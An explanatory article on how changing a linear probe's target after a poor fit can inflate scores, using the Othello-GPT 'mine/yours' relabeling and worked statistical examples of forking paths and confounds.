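# Changing a probe's target after a poor fit: researcher degrees of freedom and statistical safeguards

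## What a probe's target is and how it gets changed

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property from a neural network's internal activity while the network stays fixed. The property might be the part of speech of a word, the sentiment of a sentence or the state of a game board. If the probe predicts the property well on fresh examples, researchers conclude that the network's activity carries information about it. If it predicts badly, they can give up on the idea or relabel, which means redefining the property and training again. A better score afterwards may mean that the new definition better matches what the network represents. It may also mean that the new definition happens to fit this particular data, or that the new property is easier to predict.

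Probing developed in language research. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov) traces it to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places its most productive years between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested layers for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), researchers later applied probing to image models and to networks that learn by trial and error.

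### Activations, probes and accuracy

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations. In a large language model, a single layer can produce thousands of activations for every word. Nobody assigned them meanings, so a researcher has to test whether they encode a given property.

Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 restaurant reviews through a language model and records the activations of one layer at the end of each review. She wants to know whether that layer encodes the reviewer's verdict on the restaurant. Each review came with a rating of one to five stars, so she labels reviews with four or five stars "positive" and the rest "negative". She fits the probe on 800 reviews, the training data, and scores it on the other 200, the test data. Because the probe can draw on thousands of activations, it can easily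 fit chance patterns in the 800 reviews, a danger that Sharkey and colleagues also stress. The test data expose some of this overfitting.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant (w·h + b, where h is the list of activations). Its answer is "positive" when the total exceeds zero. Training searches for the weights w and the constant b that give the fewest mistakes, or nearly the fewest. A nonlinear probe is typically a small neural network, and it can separate classes that no single flat boundary can. But a probe with that much capacity may compute the property itself, in which case its score reflects the probe more than the network being probed. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) uses linear probes for this reason, and reports that nonlinear probes raised the accuracy for various models but didn't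 change the conclusions. However, Belinkov reports an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold.

Suppose the probe labels 132 of the 200 test reviews correctly, an accuracy of 66%. Whether that is high or low depends on the comparison, as Belinkov illustrates with a made-up score of 87.8. The simplest comparison is the base rate. Here 120 of the 200 test reviews are positive, so a rule that always answers "positive" scores 60%. The probe beats it by six percentage points, which is a poor fit. Stricter comparisons include a probe on a randomised copy of the network, which often does surprisingly well, and a control task, where the labels are arbitrary and a probe can succeed only by memorising.

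### The target, and five ways to change it

A probe's target has two parts, the property and the coding rule that assigns its value to each example. Here the property is the reviewer's verdict, but the probe was fitted to labels that a rule produced from star ratings. Sharkey and colleagues call the rule a labeling function and point out that researchers can only probe for concepts they have defined precisely enough to build good data.

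Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write the rule into the definition of what a linear probe can establish. Fix a network, a layer, a distribution D of inputs and a labelling function y. The property is linearly represented at that layer if some choice of W and b satisfies

average over x in D of loss(W·h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε,

where h(x) is the activation list for input x, W holds the weights and ε is the error the researcher will tolerate. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the left-hand side is just one minus the accuracy. Satisfying the inequality shows that the information is available at that layer. Whether the network uses it in producing its output is a separate claim, and it needs a separate experiment.

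After a poor fit, the researcher with the restaurant reviews could change her target in any of the ways below. Suppose the test set contains 70 five-star reviews, 50 four-star, 40 three-star, 20 two-star and 20 one-star.

| Change | New target in the example | Accuracy of always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Four or five stars against the rest | 60% |
| Split or merge classes | Good (4–5), mixed (3) and bad (1–2) | 60% |
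| Drop hard cases | As before, without the three-star reviews | 75% |
| Recode relative to another variable | Above or below the reviewer's own average rating | 52%, if 104 reviews lie above it |
| Move the threshold | Three stars or more against the rest | 80% |
| Rename what the probe detects | Same labels and probe, now described as detecting complaints about service | Unknown until someone labels the complaints |

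The right-hand column shows why raw scores before and after a relabeling are hard to compare. If she drops the three-star reviews and her next probe scores 76%, accuracy rises by ten points, but the margin over the constant answer shrinks from six points to one.

Under the definition above, dropping hard cases changes D. The claim now covers only reviews with a clear verdict, and an honest report of the result has to say so. Merging classes, moving the threshold and recoding against another variable all change y. Recoding may also introduce a different concept. For example, four stars from a reviewer who usually gives five becomes a mild complaint. The best-known relabeling in this literature was a recoding of this kind, which replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours" for a network trained on the board game Othello.

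Renaming a probe changes only its description. The weights, the score and every term of the inequality stay the same. Evidence about what a probe responds to can be a good reason to rename it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which components of a language model feed a probe's output. The most informative component for a sentiment probe appeared in 87 of 100 cases and responded almost identically to positive and negative prompts, which suggests that it tracks the domain of the text more than its polarity. For a truth probe, the most informative components detected falsehood. After a renaming, the old accuracy score still measures agreement with the old labels, so the probe has no score under its new name until someone writes labels for that name and tests the probe against them.

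### What a poor fit can mean

Researchers used to treat a probe's low accuracy as evidence that the network did not represent the information. Belinkov quotes one early study that interpreted low accuracy this way and another that did too, but added "or rather, not encoded in a useful way". This more cautious reading is now standard. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a negative result as weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that a linear probe could not recover the property where the researchers looked.

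When a probe fits poorly, the property may be absent, or it may be present in a form that the target does not match. The cases that Lee and colleagues collect include language models that arrange the months of the year in a circle, and others that arrange numbers along a spiral when adding. A linear probe trained to predict the month as a number from 1 to 12 needs a direction along which the months rise steadily, but on a circle December sits next to January. If the targets are instead the horizontal and vertical positions of each month on a clock face, the same kind of probe can recover both from the same activations.

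The other possible cause of a poor fit is bad labels. In the restaurant example, some people will give five stars out of politeness and then write a long complaint, and a probe that detected the complaint would be marked wrong. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), the stored labels marked some of a model's correct answers as incorrect, and the probes were trained on those labels. Correcting the labels explained almost none of the probe's misses. The largest change was in one miss rate for an 8-billion-parameter model, which fell from 0.797 to 0.779. Anyone who attributes a poor fit to bad labels can likewise correct them and see how much the results change.

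The score alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. If the property is absent from the network, recoding the target cannot add it, and any improvement comes from chance or from measuring a different property. If the target's form or labels were wrong, correcting them is the right response, and keeping them would leave a false negative in the results. There is also no particular reason to trust the first target more than the second. Belinkov notes that probing limits researchers to properties they can name in advance, often ones with existing annotated datasets, so the first target may have been chosen more for convenience than because of any theory of the network.

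If this reasoning is applied without limit, however, no evidence can count against a claim. Lee and colleagues make this point about the weak form of the hypothesis they survey, which holds that *some* features have linear representations. A counterexample never refutes it, because its defenders can always resort to "post hoc redefinition of features" and say that the feature in question was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues recommend stating the claim for one named feature, network, layer and dataset, so that evidence can refute it.

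### Choices made after the results

Psychologists described a general version of this problem before probes were common. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many defensible choices that researchers can make after seeing their results. Every change of target in the table above is a choice of this kind. The paper's example is the treatment of outliers in reaction times. Roughly 30 articles in one journal variously defined "too fast" as the fastest 2.5% of responses or as anything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. All of these cut-offs are defensible, so a researcher who wants a particular answer can pick the one that favors it. Simmons and colleagues attribute the resulting errors to ambiguity combined with the wish for a significant result, and explicitly not to malice. In their simulations, using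 four ordinary degrees of freedom together raised the false-positive rate from a nominal 5% to 60.7%.

Even if a researcher tries only one alternative target, the usual error rates may not hold if the data shaped her choice, as Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths*. Let T(y; φ) be a test of data y under analysis choices φ. The usual error rates hold if she fixes φ in advance, but not if she runs many versions and reports the best. The intermediate case is T(y; φ(y)), where she runs a single test, but other data would have led her to a different one that looked just as reasonable. These possible tests are the forking paths, and they affect the error rate even though she ran only one. In the restaurant case, she may see that three-star reviews account for many of the first probe's mistakes and drop those reviews. Had many of the mistakes been among very short reviews,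 she would probably have dropped those instead, with an equally good argument. Gelman and Loken call it "completely reasonable" for good scientists to refine hypotheses in light of the data, but they object to taking the resulting p-value at face value.

HARKing is short for hypothesizing after the results are known. Kerr, who coined the term, defines it in *HARKing* (1998) as presenting a hypothesis that the results suggested as if it had come before them. *The Costs of HARKing* illustrates it with a Texas sharpshooter who fires at a barn wall, paints targets around the bullet holes and then claims to be a good shot. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, argue that the practice carries over to machine learning, where researchers may test several ideas against a benchmark and publish only the most promising, or settle on a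 metric or dataset late. They may also settle on a probe's target late. Relabeling the target is HARKing only if the paper presents the second target as the original one.

A result is exploratory if the data used to score the target also influenced the choice of target, and confirmatory if the researcher fixed the target before those data could influence her. Separately, a relabeling is open if the paper reports the earlier target and how it scored, and undisclosed if it doesn't. An exploratory result stays exploratory when the relabeling is open, but readers can then recognize it as exploratory, give it less weight, and see that it still needs a confirmatory test.

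Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, gives an example of reporting a poor result openly. The study tested whether a language model's activations, recorded before it answers, carry information about the path it will not choose in a small symbolic world. Sion preregistered the probe, making a dated record of the hypothesis, target and decision rule before the test. The probe scored 0.020, against 0.195 for a baseline that used only the text and the observed choice. A follow-up then revealed a flaw in the setup, since knowing the chosen path could reveal the unchosen one by elimination. A redesigned test removed this flaw and scored 0.521, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Sion labels the follow-up work exploratory, keeps the original failure in the abstract, and declines to conclude that the representation is absent.

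Many papers give readers less information. Sharkey and colleagues observe that in related work on tracing the circuits behind a network's behaviour, researchers usually go through several rounds of hypothesis and test, then publish only the final description. They may do this without meaning to mislead anyone. If a probing paper does the same, readers cannot tell whether the researchers fixed the target in advance or reached it on the fourth attempt.

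## A relabeling that held up: board colours in Othello-GPT

Othello is a game for two players, black and white, on a board of 64 squares. Each move places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change the colour of discs far from where the new disc lands, and a disc may change colour many times in a game, so working out the board position from a list of moves requires some computation.

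In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on such lists to see whether it would learn that computation. The model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers with 512 activations per move, and the version discussed here learned from 20 million games of random legal play. It received the names of the squares played, in order, and learned to predict the next one. Nobody gave it the rules or a description of the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and retrained the model. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

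### The first target: black, white or empty

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The board starts with 60 empty squares and each move fills one, so on average about 30 of the 64 squares, or 47%, are empty. A probe that always predicts "empty" is therefore wrong about 53% of the time. The linear probe did better, but its error was still 20.4% at the best layer. A linear probe had an error of 27.6% at the same layer of a network with random weights, so training the network lowered the error by only about seven points. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer had an error of 1.7% on the trained network. On the random network, it did hardly better than the linear probe.

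From this Li and colleagues concluded that the representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". They also had evidence that the network uses this representation. They adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe decoded a different state for one chosen square, and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case, counting both missed legal moves and predicted illegal ones, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. So there was already good evidence that the network tracked the board, and the poor fit was specific to linear probes with this target.

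### The second target: mine, yours or empty

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained network but recoded the colours relative to the player whose turn it was. On black's turns they labelled black discs "mine" and white discs "yours", and on white's turns they did the reverse. Empty squares stayed empty. They trained a linear probe for each layer and tested it on 1,000 held-out games. The table gives the probes' accuracies in percent.

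| Layer | Old labels, linear probe | Old labels, nonlinear probe | New labels, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The linear probe's accuracy stays at about 75% at every layer with the old labels, but rises from layer to layer with the new ones and ends slightly above that of the best nonlinear probe on the old labels. This rise is what one would expect if the network builds up its estimate of the board in stages.

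The two papers report different accuracies for a linear probe trained on the old labels. Li and colleagues' error of 20.4% is an accuracy of 79.6%, which is 4.6 points higher than Nanda and colleagues report for the same network. Neither paper explains the gap, but the two teams divided their data differently. Li and colleagues split pairs of activations and square states at random, so positions from a single game could land in both the training and the test data. Positions one move apart are nearly identical, and a probe tested on near-copies of its training examples can score higher than it would on new games. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-ran the linear probe with whole games held out and got 74.5%, which fits this explanation.

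That may not be the full explanation, though. A linear probe has only 1,536 weights per square, so it can memorise little. The nonlinear probe can memorise more, yet its best score in the earlier paper (98.3%) is no higher than in the later one (98.7%). The safe way to judge the relabeling is to compare columns of the table above, because one team tested both targets in the same way.

### Why a linear probe cannot read the colour

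Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Suppose one direction in the activations stores the product m = c × t, and another stores t.

| Disc | Player to move | Stored product m | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (c = +1) | Black (t = +1) | +1 | black | mine |
| Black (c = +1) | White (t = −1) | −1 | black | yours |
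| White (c = −1) | Black (t = +1) | −1 | white | yours |
| White (c = −1) | White (t = −1) | +1 | white | mine |

A linear probe for colour computes w·m + v·t + b and predicts "black" when the total is positive. Getting both black rows right requires w + v + b > 0 and −w − v + b > 0, and adding these gives b > 0. Getting both white rows right requires −w + v + b < 0 and w − v + b < 0, which add to give b < 0. Since b can't be both positive and negative, no linear probe can read colour across both players' turns.

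Some weights would classify three of the four rows correctly, but ordinary training doesn't find them. If the four rows are equally common, colour is uncorrelated with m and with t, so the usual training loss is lowest when both weights are zero, and the probe predicts colour no better than chance.

Empty squares are easy to identify, since a square is occupied once somebody has played there. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could separate empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy partway through the first layer. A probe that classified every empty square correctly (47% of squares) and guessed the colour of the other 53% at random would score 73.5%. The observed scores are slightly higher, from 74.4% to 75.0%, which may be because some squares tend to hold one colour at a given stage of the game.

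The new labels remove this difficulty because m is itself the label. A nonlinear probe can also recover the old label by multiplying m by t, and Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probe did something similar. If a linear probe is trained only on black's turns, t never changes and m equals c, so the probe should fit even the old labels. On white's turns, the same probe should then predict the opposite colour for every disc.

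### How Nanda arrived at the new labels

Nanda has described the work in detail, including the guesses and dead ends. The core work took him about 20 hours. He doubted the nonlinear result because he expected networks to store features as directions. He began by tracing which parts of Othello-GPT drove its predictions, with no new label in mind.

He took the first 30 moves of a game and made a second version that differed only in the last move, which changed one square from a legal next move to an illegal one. He then copied the values of single neurons from the first run into the second. Copying only neuron 1393 in layer 5 (L5N1393) restored about 75% of the original prediction for that square.

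To find out what this neuron responded to, Nanda averaged the boards from the 1% of about 3,000 moves where it was most active. Some of these positions had a black disc on D1 and a white one on E2, and others had the reverse. When he swapped the colours on alternate moves, the pattern became clean, with one player's disc on D1 and the other player's on E2. Nanda says he doesn't recall exactly how he got the idea of swapping the colours. He thinks he had noticed that the neuron's activity alternated within each game, but not on the same turns in every game, and had then seen both colour patterns among the top examples. A few other neurons also made sense only with the colours swapped.

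He guessed only then that linear probes had failed because the players take turns. He chose the test that was quickest to program, using one probe for odd moves and another for even moves, at a layer he picked without comparing alternatives. Both probes worked. The description of the colours as "mine" and "yours" came afterwards, and he credits it to Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher. The published paper omits most of this history.

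### What protected the result

Nanda got the idea for the recoding from what the neuron responded to, before he had trained any probe on it. His choice still depended on data. If the neuron had followed another pattern, he would presumably have tried a different label, and Gelman and Loken would count that as a forking path. But he chose the label without using the score, which was a probe's accuracy on held-out games. If he had instead tried twenty recodings and kept the one with the best score, some of that score might have been luck.

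The gain was also far too large to be due to chance. At layer 6, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 99.6%. Squares within a game are not independent. In the worst case, every square in a game would be right or wrong together, and the 1,000 games would count as only 1,000 observations. Even then, the margin of error on the lower score would be about three points, much smaller than the gain of nearly 25.

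A large gain can also come from an easier target, but there is good evidence against that here. The recoding leaves empty squares unchanged and swaps the two disc labels on half the turns, so always answering "empty" scores the same as before. Garg also measured how well simple summaries of the moves predict each target without working out which discs have flipped. Knowing only the square and the move number gives 62% accuracy for both targets, about the same as the 61.8% that Nanda and colleagues report for guessing the most common state of each square at each move. Adding who first placed a disc on the square, and when, raises this to 80% for the old target and 81% for the new one. The new target is therefore barely easier, yet the linear probe's accuracy rises from 74.5% to 98.6%.

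Garg's comparison also shows that the linear probe's 74.5% accuracy with the old labels is lower than that of a rule that assigns each disc to whoever placed it and ignores flips. That score is therefore no evidence that the network computes flips. With the new labels, the probe closes 92% of the gap between that rule's score and a perfect score.

Nanda also tested the consequence of the derivation above. The probe trained on odd moves predicted the board on even moves fairly well once he swapped its two colour predictions, although it was less accurate in the corners. The two probes' learned directions were close to exact opposites. He measured this on only 100 games and left out the opening and closing moves. Still, if the new label had fit only by chance, there would be no reason to expect such a reversal.

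The interventions are strong evidence that the network uses the board, but weaker evidence for one labelling over the other. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at each layer:

x′ = x + α·p,

where x is the list of activations, p is the direction and α sets the size of the push. Over 1,000 test cases this left an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.72 with no intervention. However, the older method, which used the nonlinear black-and-white probe, left 0.12. Both methods work, and the advantage of the new one is that a single addition replaces several rounds of optimisation. A more direct contest between the labels would also have pushed along the directions of the failed linear probe, and the paper doesn't report that test. It does report attention heads, the components that pass information between moves, that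 attend only to one's own moves or only to the opponent's. This is separate evidence that the network works in relative terms.

Nanda later learned that Olah had discussed the original result with Martin Wattenberg, an author of both papers. As Nanda understands it, Olah predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the representation was truly nonlinear. The account is second-hand, and the prediction covered the form of the representation but not which recoding would reveal it. Still, the prediction came before the evidence for a linear representation.

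### Weak points in the evidence

The random-network baseline in the 2023 paper looks wrong. Nanda and colleagues report that a linear probe on a randomly initialised network scores between 33.9% and 37%. Always answering "empty" would score about 47%, and guessing the most common state of each square scores 61.8%. A properly trained probe should at least learn to make that second guess. Li and colleagues got 71% to 73% from linear probes on a random network with the old labels. The low baseline exaggerates the trained network's advantage and leaves the paper without a usable random-network score for the new target. Garg's 81% is a better reference point, and the trained network's result is still well above it.

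The same table contains another doubtful figure, an accuracy of 90.9% for the new target on activations before the first layer. Elsewhere the paper reports 76.8% at that point for telling empty squares from occupied ones. A probe that correctly classifies a square into one of the three states has also correctly classified it as empty or occupied, so the two figures cannot describe the same activations and the same test. The table above therefore starts at layer 1.

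The paper also has no control task, so it doesn't measure selectivity, the margin by which a probe does better on real labels than on arbitrary ones. The failed probe for black and white partly makes up for this. It had the same form and number of classes and used the same activations, but its accuracy stayed at 75%. If linear probes of this size could fit almost any labelling of the board, this one should have fitted black and white too.

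Another objection is that a researcher who can recode the target freely can make almost any representation look linear. Nanda and colleagues raise a version of this. If a network stores the square of a distance, one person could call that a nonlinear representation of distance and another a linear representation of squared distance. They concede that the natural choice "may be in the eye of the beholder". In Othello, the absolute and relative labels carry the same information once one knows whose turn it is, which is why they say their results don't contradict the earlier ones. The relabeling did overturn the claim that the representation is essentially nonlinear. The relative labels are preferable because neurons and attention heads follow them too, and this evidence doesn't depend on the probe's score.

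The board representation also doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the correct board, increasingly so towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may have simpler ways to find a legal move when few squares are left. Interventions in the second half of the game still worked, with 0.112 errors against 1.988, so the board representation still affects the network's moves there, though other factors may too.

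### Replications and later use

Garg's replication is the most informative because it tests both targets side by side. It takes eight positions from each of 1,000 random games and splits the games into 60% for fitting, 20% for choosing the layer and the type of probe, and 20% for a single final test. The probes had only about 4,700 training positions per square, so their accuracies are probably somewhat low. The nonlinear probe on the old labels reached 89%, compared with 98.7% for Nanda and colleagues, but the linear probe on the new labels was only about one point below theirs. Garg's paper is a single-author preprint, but its main figures agree closely with the 2023 table.

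*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports 99.4% accuracy for a three-class linear probe at layer 5, on a larger test set of 10,000 games. Nanda and colleagues give the same accuracy for that layer. The paper then removes the probe's directions from the activations and trains a new probe on what remains. Accuracy falls to 33%, which the paper takes as proof that the network holds only one representation of the board. But 33% is again below the 47% that always answering "empty" would score, and this needs an explanation before the steep fall can count as strong evidence that no second linear copy exists.

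In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello moves. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples. This supports the broader claim that models learn the board layout from moves alone, but their main result doesn't compare the two ways of coding colour.

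Other researchers have simply adopted the new labels. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) trains separate linear probes for one's own discs, the opponent's discs and empty squares. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses the same three classes and looks for structure shared by the probes for different squares. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) assumes a linear readout, chooses layer 5 for its high accuracy, and then turns to detecting broken rules. These studies show that the labels have been useful for further research, but they support the relabeling less strongly than a fresh comparison with black and white would.

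Most of this evidence also comes from one network design trained on random play. Li and colleagues trained a second version on championship games between human experts, and probes recovered its board less accurately. The lowest error was 23.6% for the linear probe and 9.4% for the nonlinear probe. The 2023 accuracies are for the random-play version only, so they don't show how much the same recoding would improve the poor fit on the championship version.

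## How much relabeling can inflate a probe's score

Relabeling can raise a probe's score even if the new target describes the network no better than the old one. Some of the increase may be chance gain, which comes from choosing the label on the same data used to score the probe and disappears on new data. There may also be confound gain, which arises when the new label coincides with a property that is easier to decode. Confound gain persists on new data of the same kind, so a check that detects chance gain can miss it entirely.

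### Chance gain from ten recodings

The following example is invented. The researcher from the restaurant example has 400 new one-sentence reviews, 200 positive and 200 negative. Her probe labels 200 of them correctly, or 50%, which is no better than chance. She also has ten yes/no facts about each review, such as whether it mentions a price, names a dish or was posted on a weekend. Each fact is true of about half the reviews and is unrelated to the reviewer's verdict, the probe's answers and the other nine facts.

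She wonders whether the network codes the verdict relative to something else, as Othello-GPT codes colour relative to the player whose turn it is. So she changes the label to "verdict XOR price" (XOR means "exclusive or"), which keeps the verdict for reviews that don't mention a price and reverses it for reviews that do. She then scores the probe's old answers against the new labels, without retraining it.

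The recoding reverses whether the probe's answer counts as correct for every review that mentions a price. Suppose that 110 of the 200 reviews the probe got wrong mention a price, but only 90 of the 200 it got right do. After the recoding, the probe is correct on those 110 reviews and on the 110 it got right that don't mention a price, for a score of 220 out of 400, or 55%. The probe is no better than before, and its score rose only because the reviews it got wrong happened to mention a price slightly more often.

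How often will luck do this much? Each recoded score behaves like 400 coin tosses, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 points. The researcher can also use a recoding in either direction, because a score of 45% becomes 55% once she swaps the names of the two classes. A two-sided test at the 5% level will call any score more than 4.9 points from 50% significant. A single recoding passes this test 5% of the time. The probability that at least one of ten passes is

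1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

The largest of ten such deviations averages about 1.9 standard errors, so her best recoding will score about 54.7% on average. On 400 fresh reviews, she should expect the same recoding to score 50%.

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of recodings and other sizes of test set.

| Recodings tried | Chance that at least one passes | Average best score, 100 items | Average best score, 400 items | Average best score, 10,000 items |
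|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 50.4% |
| 5 | 23% | 57.8% | 53.9% | 50.8% |
| 10 | 40% | 59.4% | 54.7% | 50.9% |
| 20 | 64% | 60.8% | 55.4% | 51.1% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.7% | 56.9% | 51.4% |

More test items shrink the false gain, but they don't make a falsely significant result less likely. With 10,000 items, a gain of one point is enough to pass. The number of recodings also grows faster than the number of facts. If the researcher also combines facts in pairs, her ten facts give 55 recodings, and the chance that at least one passes is 94%.

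### Overlapping labels and retrained probes

Alternative targets usually overlap much more than these ten. In the original restaurant test set of 200 reviews, "four stars or more" and "three stars or more" differ only on the 40 three-star reviews. In the XOR example, if two facts agree on 90% of the reviews, the scores of the two recodings have a correlation of 0.8, so trying the second adds little to the chance of passing. If all ten facts agreed on every review, she would in effect have made one try, with a 5% chance of passing.

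One way to express this is as an effective number of tries, the number of independent tries that would carry the same risk. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who tests two outcome measures, correlated at 0.5, and also their average. At least one of the three tests was falsely significant in 9.5% of samples. The rate would have been 14.3% for three independent tests and 9.8% for two, so the three overlapping tests carried about the same risk as two independent ones.

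Researchers normally retrain the probe after changing its target, which changes the calculation. Suppose again that nothing in the activations predicts the recoded labels. A probe trained on reversed labels gives reversed answers and gets the same score, so the researcher no longer gains by swapping the class names and benefits only from scores above chance. The chance that at least one of ten retrained probes exceeds the same threshold falls to 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%, and the best score averages 53.8%.

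However, retraining also lets the probe learn a recoded label that the activations do carry. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, an online post, discusses evidence that linear probes can read the XOR of two seemingly unrelated features. One commenter tested this by putting the name Alice or Bob in front of product reviews. Probes for the name and for the sentiment each scored above 90%, and a probe for their XOR scored up to 75%. Another commenter pointed out that a probe can score about 75% by computing "at least one is true", which agrees with XOR in three of the four combinations. Such a gain may well persist on new data. But some commenters think these XORs are a by-product of how networks pack many features together, so successfully probing for one is weak evidence that the network uses the recoded concept.

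Some probes in the same discussion scored well below 50%, which puzzled readers, since a probe that has learned nothing should do about as well as guessing. Small datasets can produce such scores. Each of the two sets had 1,500 statements, with 80% used for training. If statements about India are no more likely than others to be true in the dataset as a whole, but happen to be true more often in the training part, they must be true less often in the test part. A probe that has learned to call statements about India true will then be wrong more than half the time. A researcher who counts scores either above or below 50% as evidence could report this artifact as a finding.

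Those probes also had 5,120 activations as inputs but only 2,400 training statements. This makes overfitting so easy that training scores are no help in choosing between targets. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) warns that some measures of class separation "inflate catastrophically" under these conditions. It also reports that scores pooled over several rotating train and test splits varied by chance about 1.4 times as much as scores from a single held-out split. A factor of that size would raise the 2.5-point standard error above to 3.5 points.

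### Choosing one relabeling after reading the errors

Suppose the researcher tries only one recoding. She reads through the probe's 200 mistakes, notices that many of them mention a price, and recodes by price. Her risk of a false positive can exceed 5% even though she ran only one test, because she chose the recoding after seeing the mistakes.

But in the example, where the probe's answers stay fixed, the new score depends only on how many mistakes and how many correct answers mention a price. A researcher who searches the mistakes for a pattern is comparing the ten facts by eye. If she spots the strongest pattern, she will choose the same recoding as if she had run all ten, with the same average score of 54.7% and the same 40% risk. If she is less observant, her risk is between 5% and 40%.

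Gelman and Loken describe how a researcher with several reasonable measures may argue that the one with a significant result is probably the least noisy, and then draw conclusions from that measure alone. The researcher may be right about the noise, just as the label that a probe fits best may well be the closest to what the network represents. But this reasoning makes it easy to miss the mistake of using the same score both to choose the label and to test it.

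One of their cases resembles merging a probe's classes. Beall and Tracy reported in 2013 that women at peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink, but a pattern in red alone or pink alone would have fit their theory equally well. They also counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile, while a similar study published in the same journal that year used days 7 to 14. Gelman and Loken accept that Beall and Tracy did not search for a significant result, but still count these choices as forking paths.

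Gelman and Loken find a researcher's claim that she would have chosen the same target whatever the errors had looked like implausible if nobody wrote the choice down in advance. They have more sympathy for the reply that a paper should report what she found, including the target the data led her to. But they point out that she then has to give up the p-value, because she can no longer claim that a result this extreme would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

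### What a very large gain rules out

The gain from relabeling is often too large to be luck. In the XOR example, a rise from 50% to 75% would be ten standard errors. The chance of any one recoding producing that by luck is about 1 in 10²³, so no realistic number of tries would produce it. Gelman and Loken say that multiple comparisons matter little when real differences and samples are large and measurements are precise. The gain of nearly 25 points in Othello-GPT is a case like this.

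*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) applies the argument to the choice of layer. It tests probes meant to detect when a request leaves out information the model needs, and picks the best layer after scanning all of them. Its weakest main result is an AUROC of 0.686 on 423 examples. (AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The result is about 7.2 standard errors above chance, with a p-value near 2 × 10⁻¹³. This is far below the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of about 0.001, which is the usual 0.05 divided by the 49 layers.

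This shows that the layer search did not create the signal. The reported size can still be too high, because chance tends to inflate the best of many scores even when all of them reflect something real. The paper therefore treats its scores on held-out subject areas as optimistic upper bounds. The correction also covers only the choices that somebody counted. Simmons and colleagues reject it as a general remedy because nobody can say how many choices contributed to a given finding.

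The gain's size matters relative to its standard error, which can be wrong. Suppose the 400 reviews were really 20 originals, each in 20 rewordings, and that all the rewordings of an original shared the same ten facts and the probe got them all right or all wrong. With only 20 independent observations, the standard error would be 11.2 points, and a score of 75% would be only 2.2 standard errors above chance. With ten recodings to choose from, at least one would do that well about 23% of the time. A difference can also be too large to believe. Gelman and Loken discuss a small survey in which vote intentions differed by about 20 points between phases of the menstrual cycle. They attribute the difference to noise because few people change their vote during a campaign.

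Even a correct standard error doesn't help with confounds.

### Confound gain from sentence length

This example is also invented. The researcher gives up on the verdict and instead labels each review by whether the reviewer gives a reason. By coincidence, 200 of the 400 reviews do. Giving a reason takes more words, so the new label closely tracks sentence length. She trains a new probe on other reviews labelled the same way, and it learns only whether a sentence has more than 15 words.

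| | More than 15 words | 15 words or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a reason | 180, all marked right | 20, all marked wrong |
| Gives no reason | 20, all marked wrong | 180, all marked right |

The probe scores 90% on the revised target, up from 50% on the old one. On 400 new reviews from the same site, it should score about 90%, with a standard error of 1.5 points. A confirmation set is held-out data that she does not look at until she has settled on the revised target. It would not expose the problem if it came from the same site. A test set with 100 reviews in each cell of the table would expose it, because the probe would score 50% on that set.

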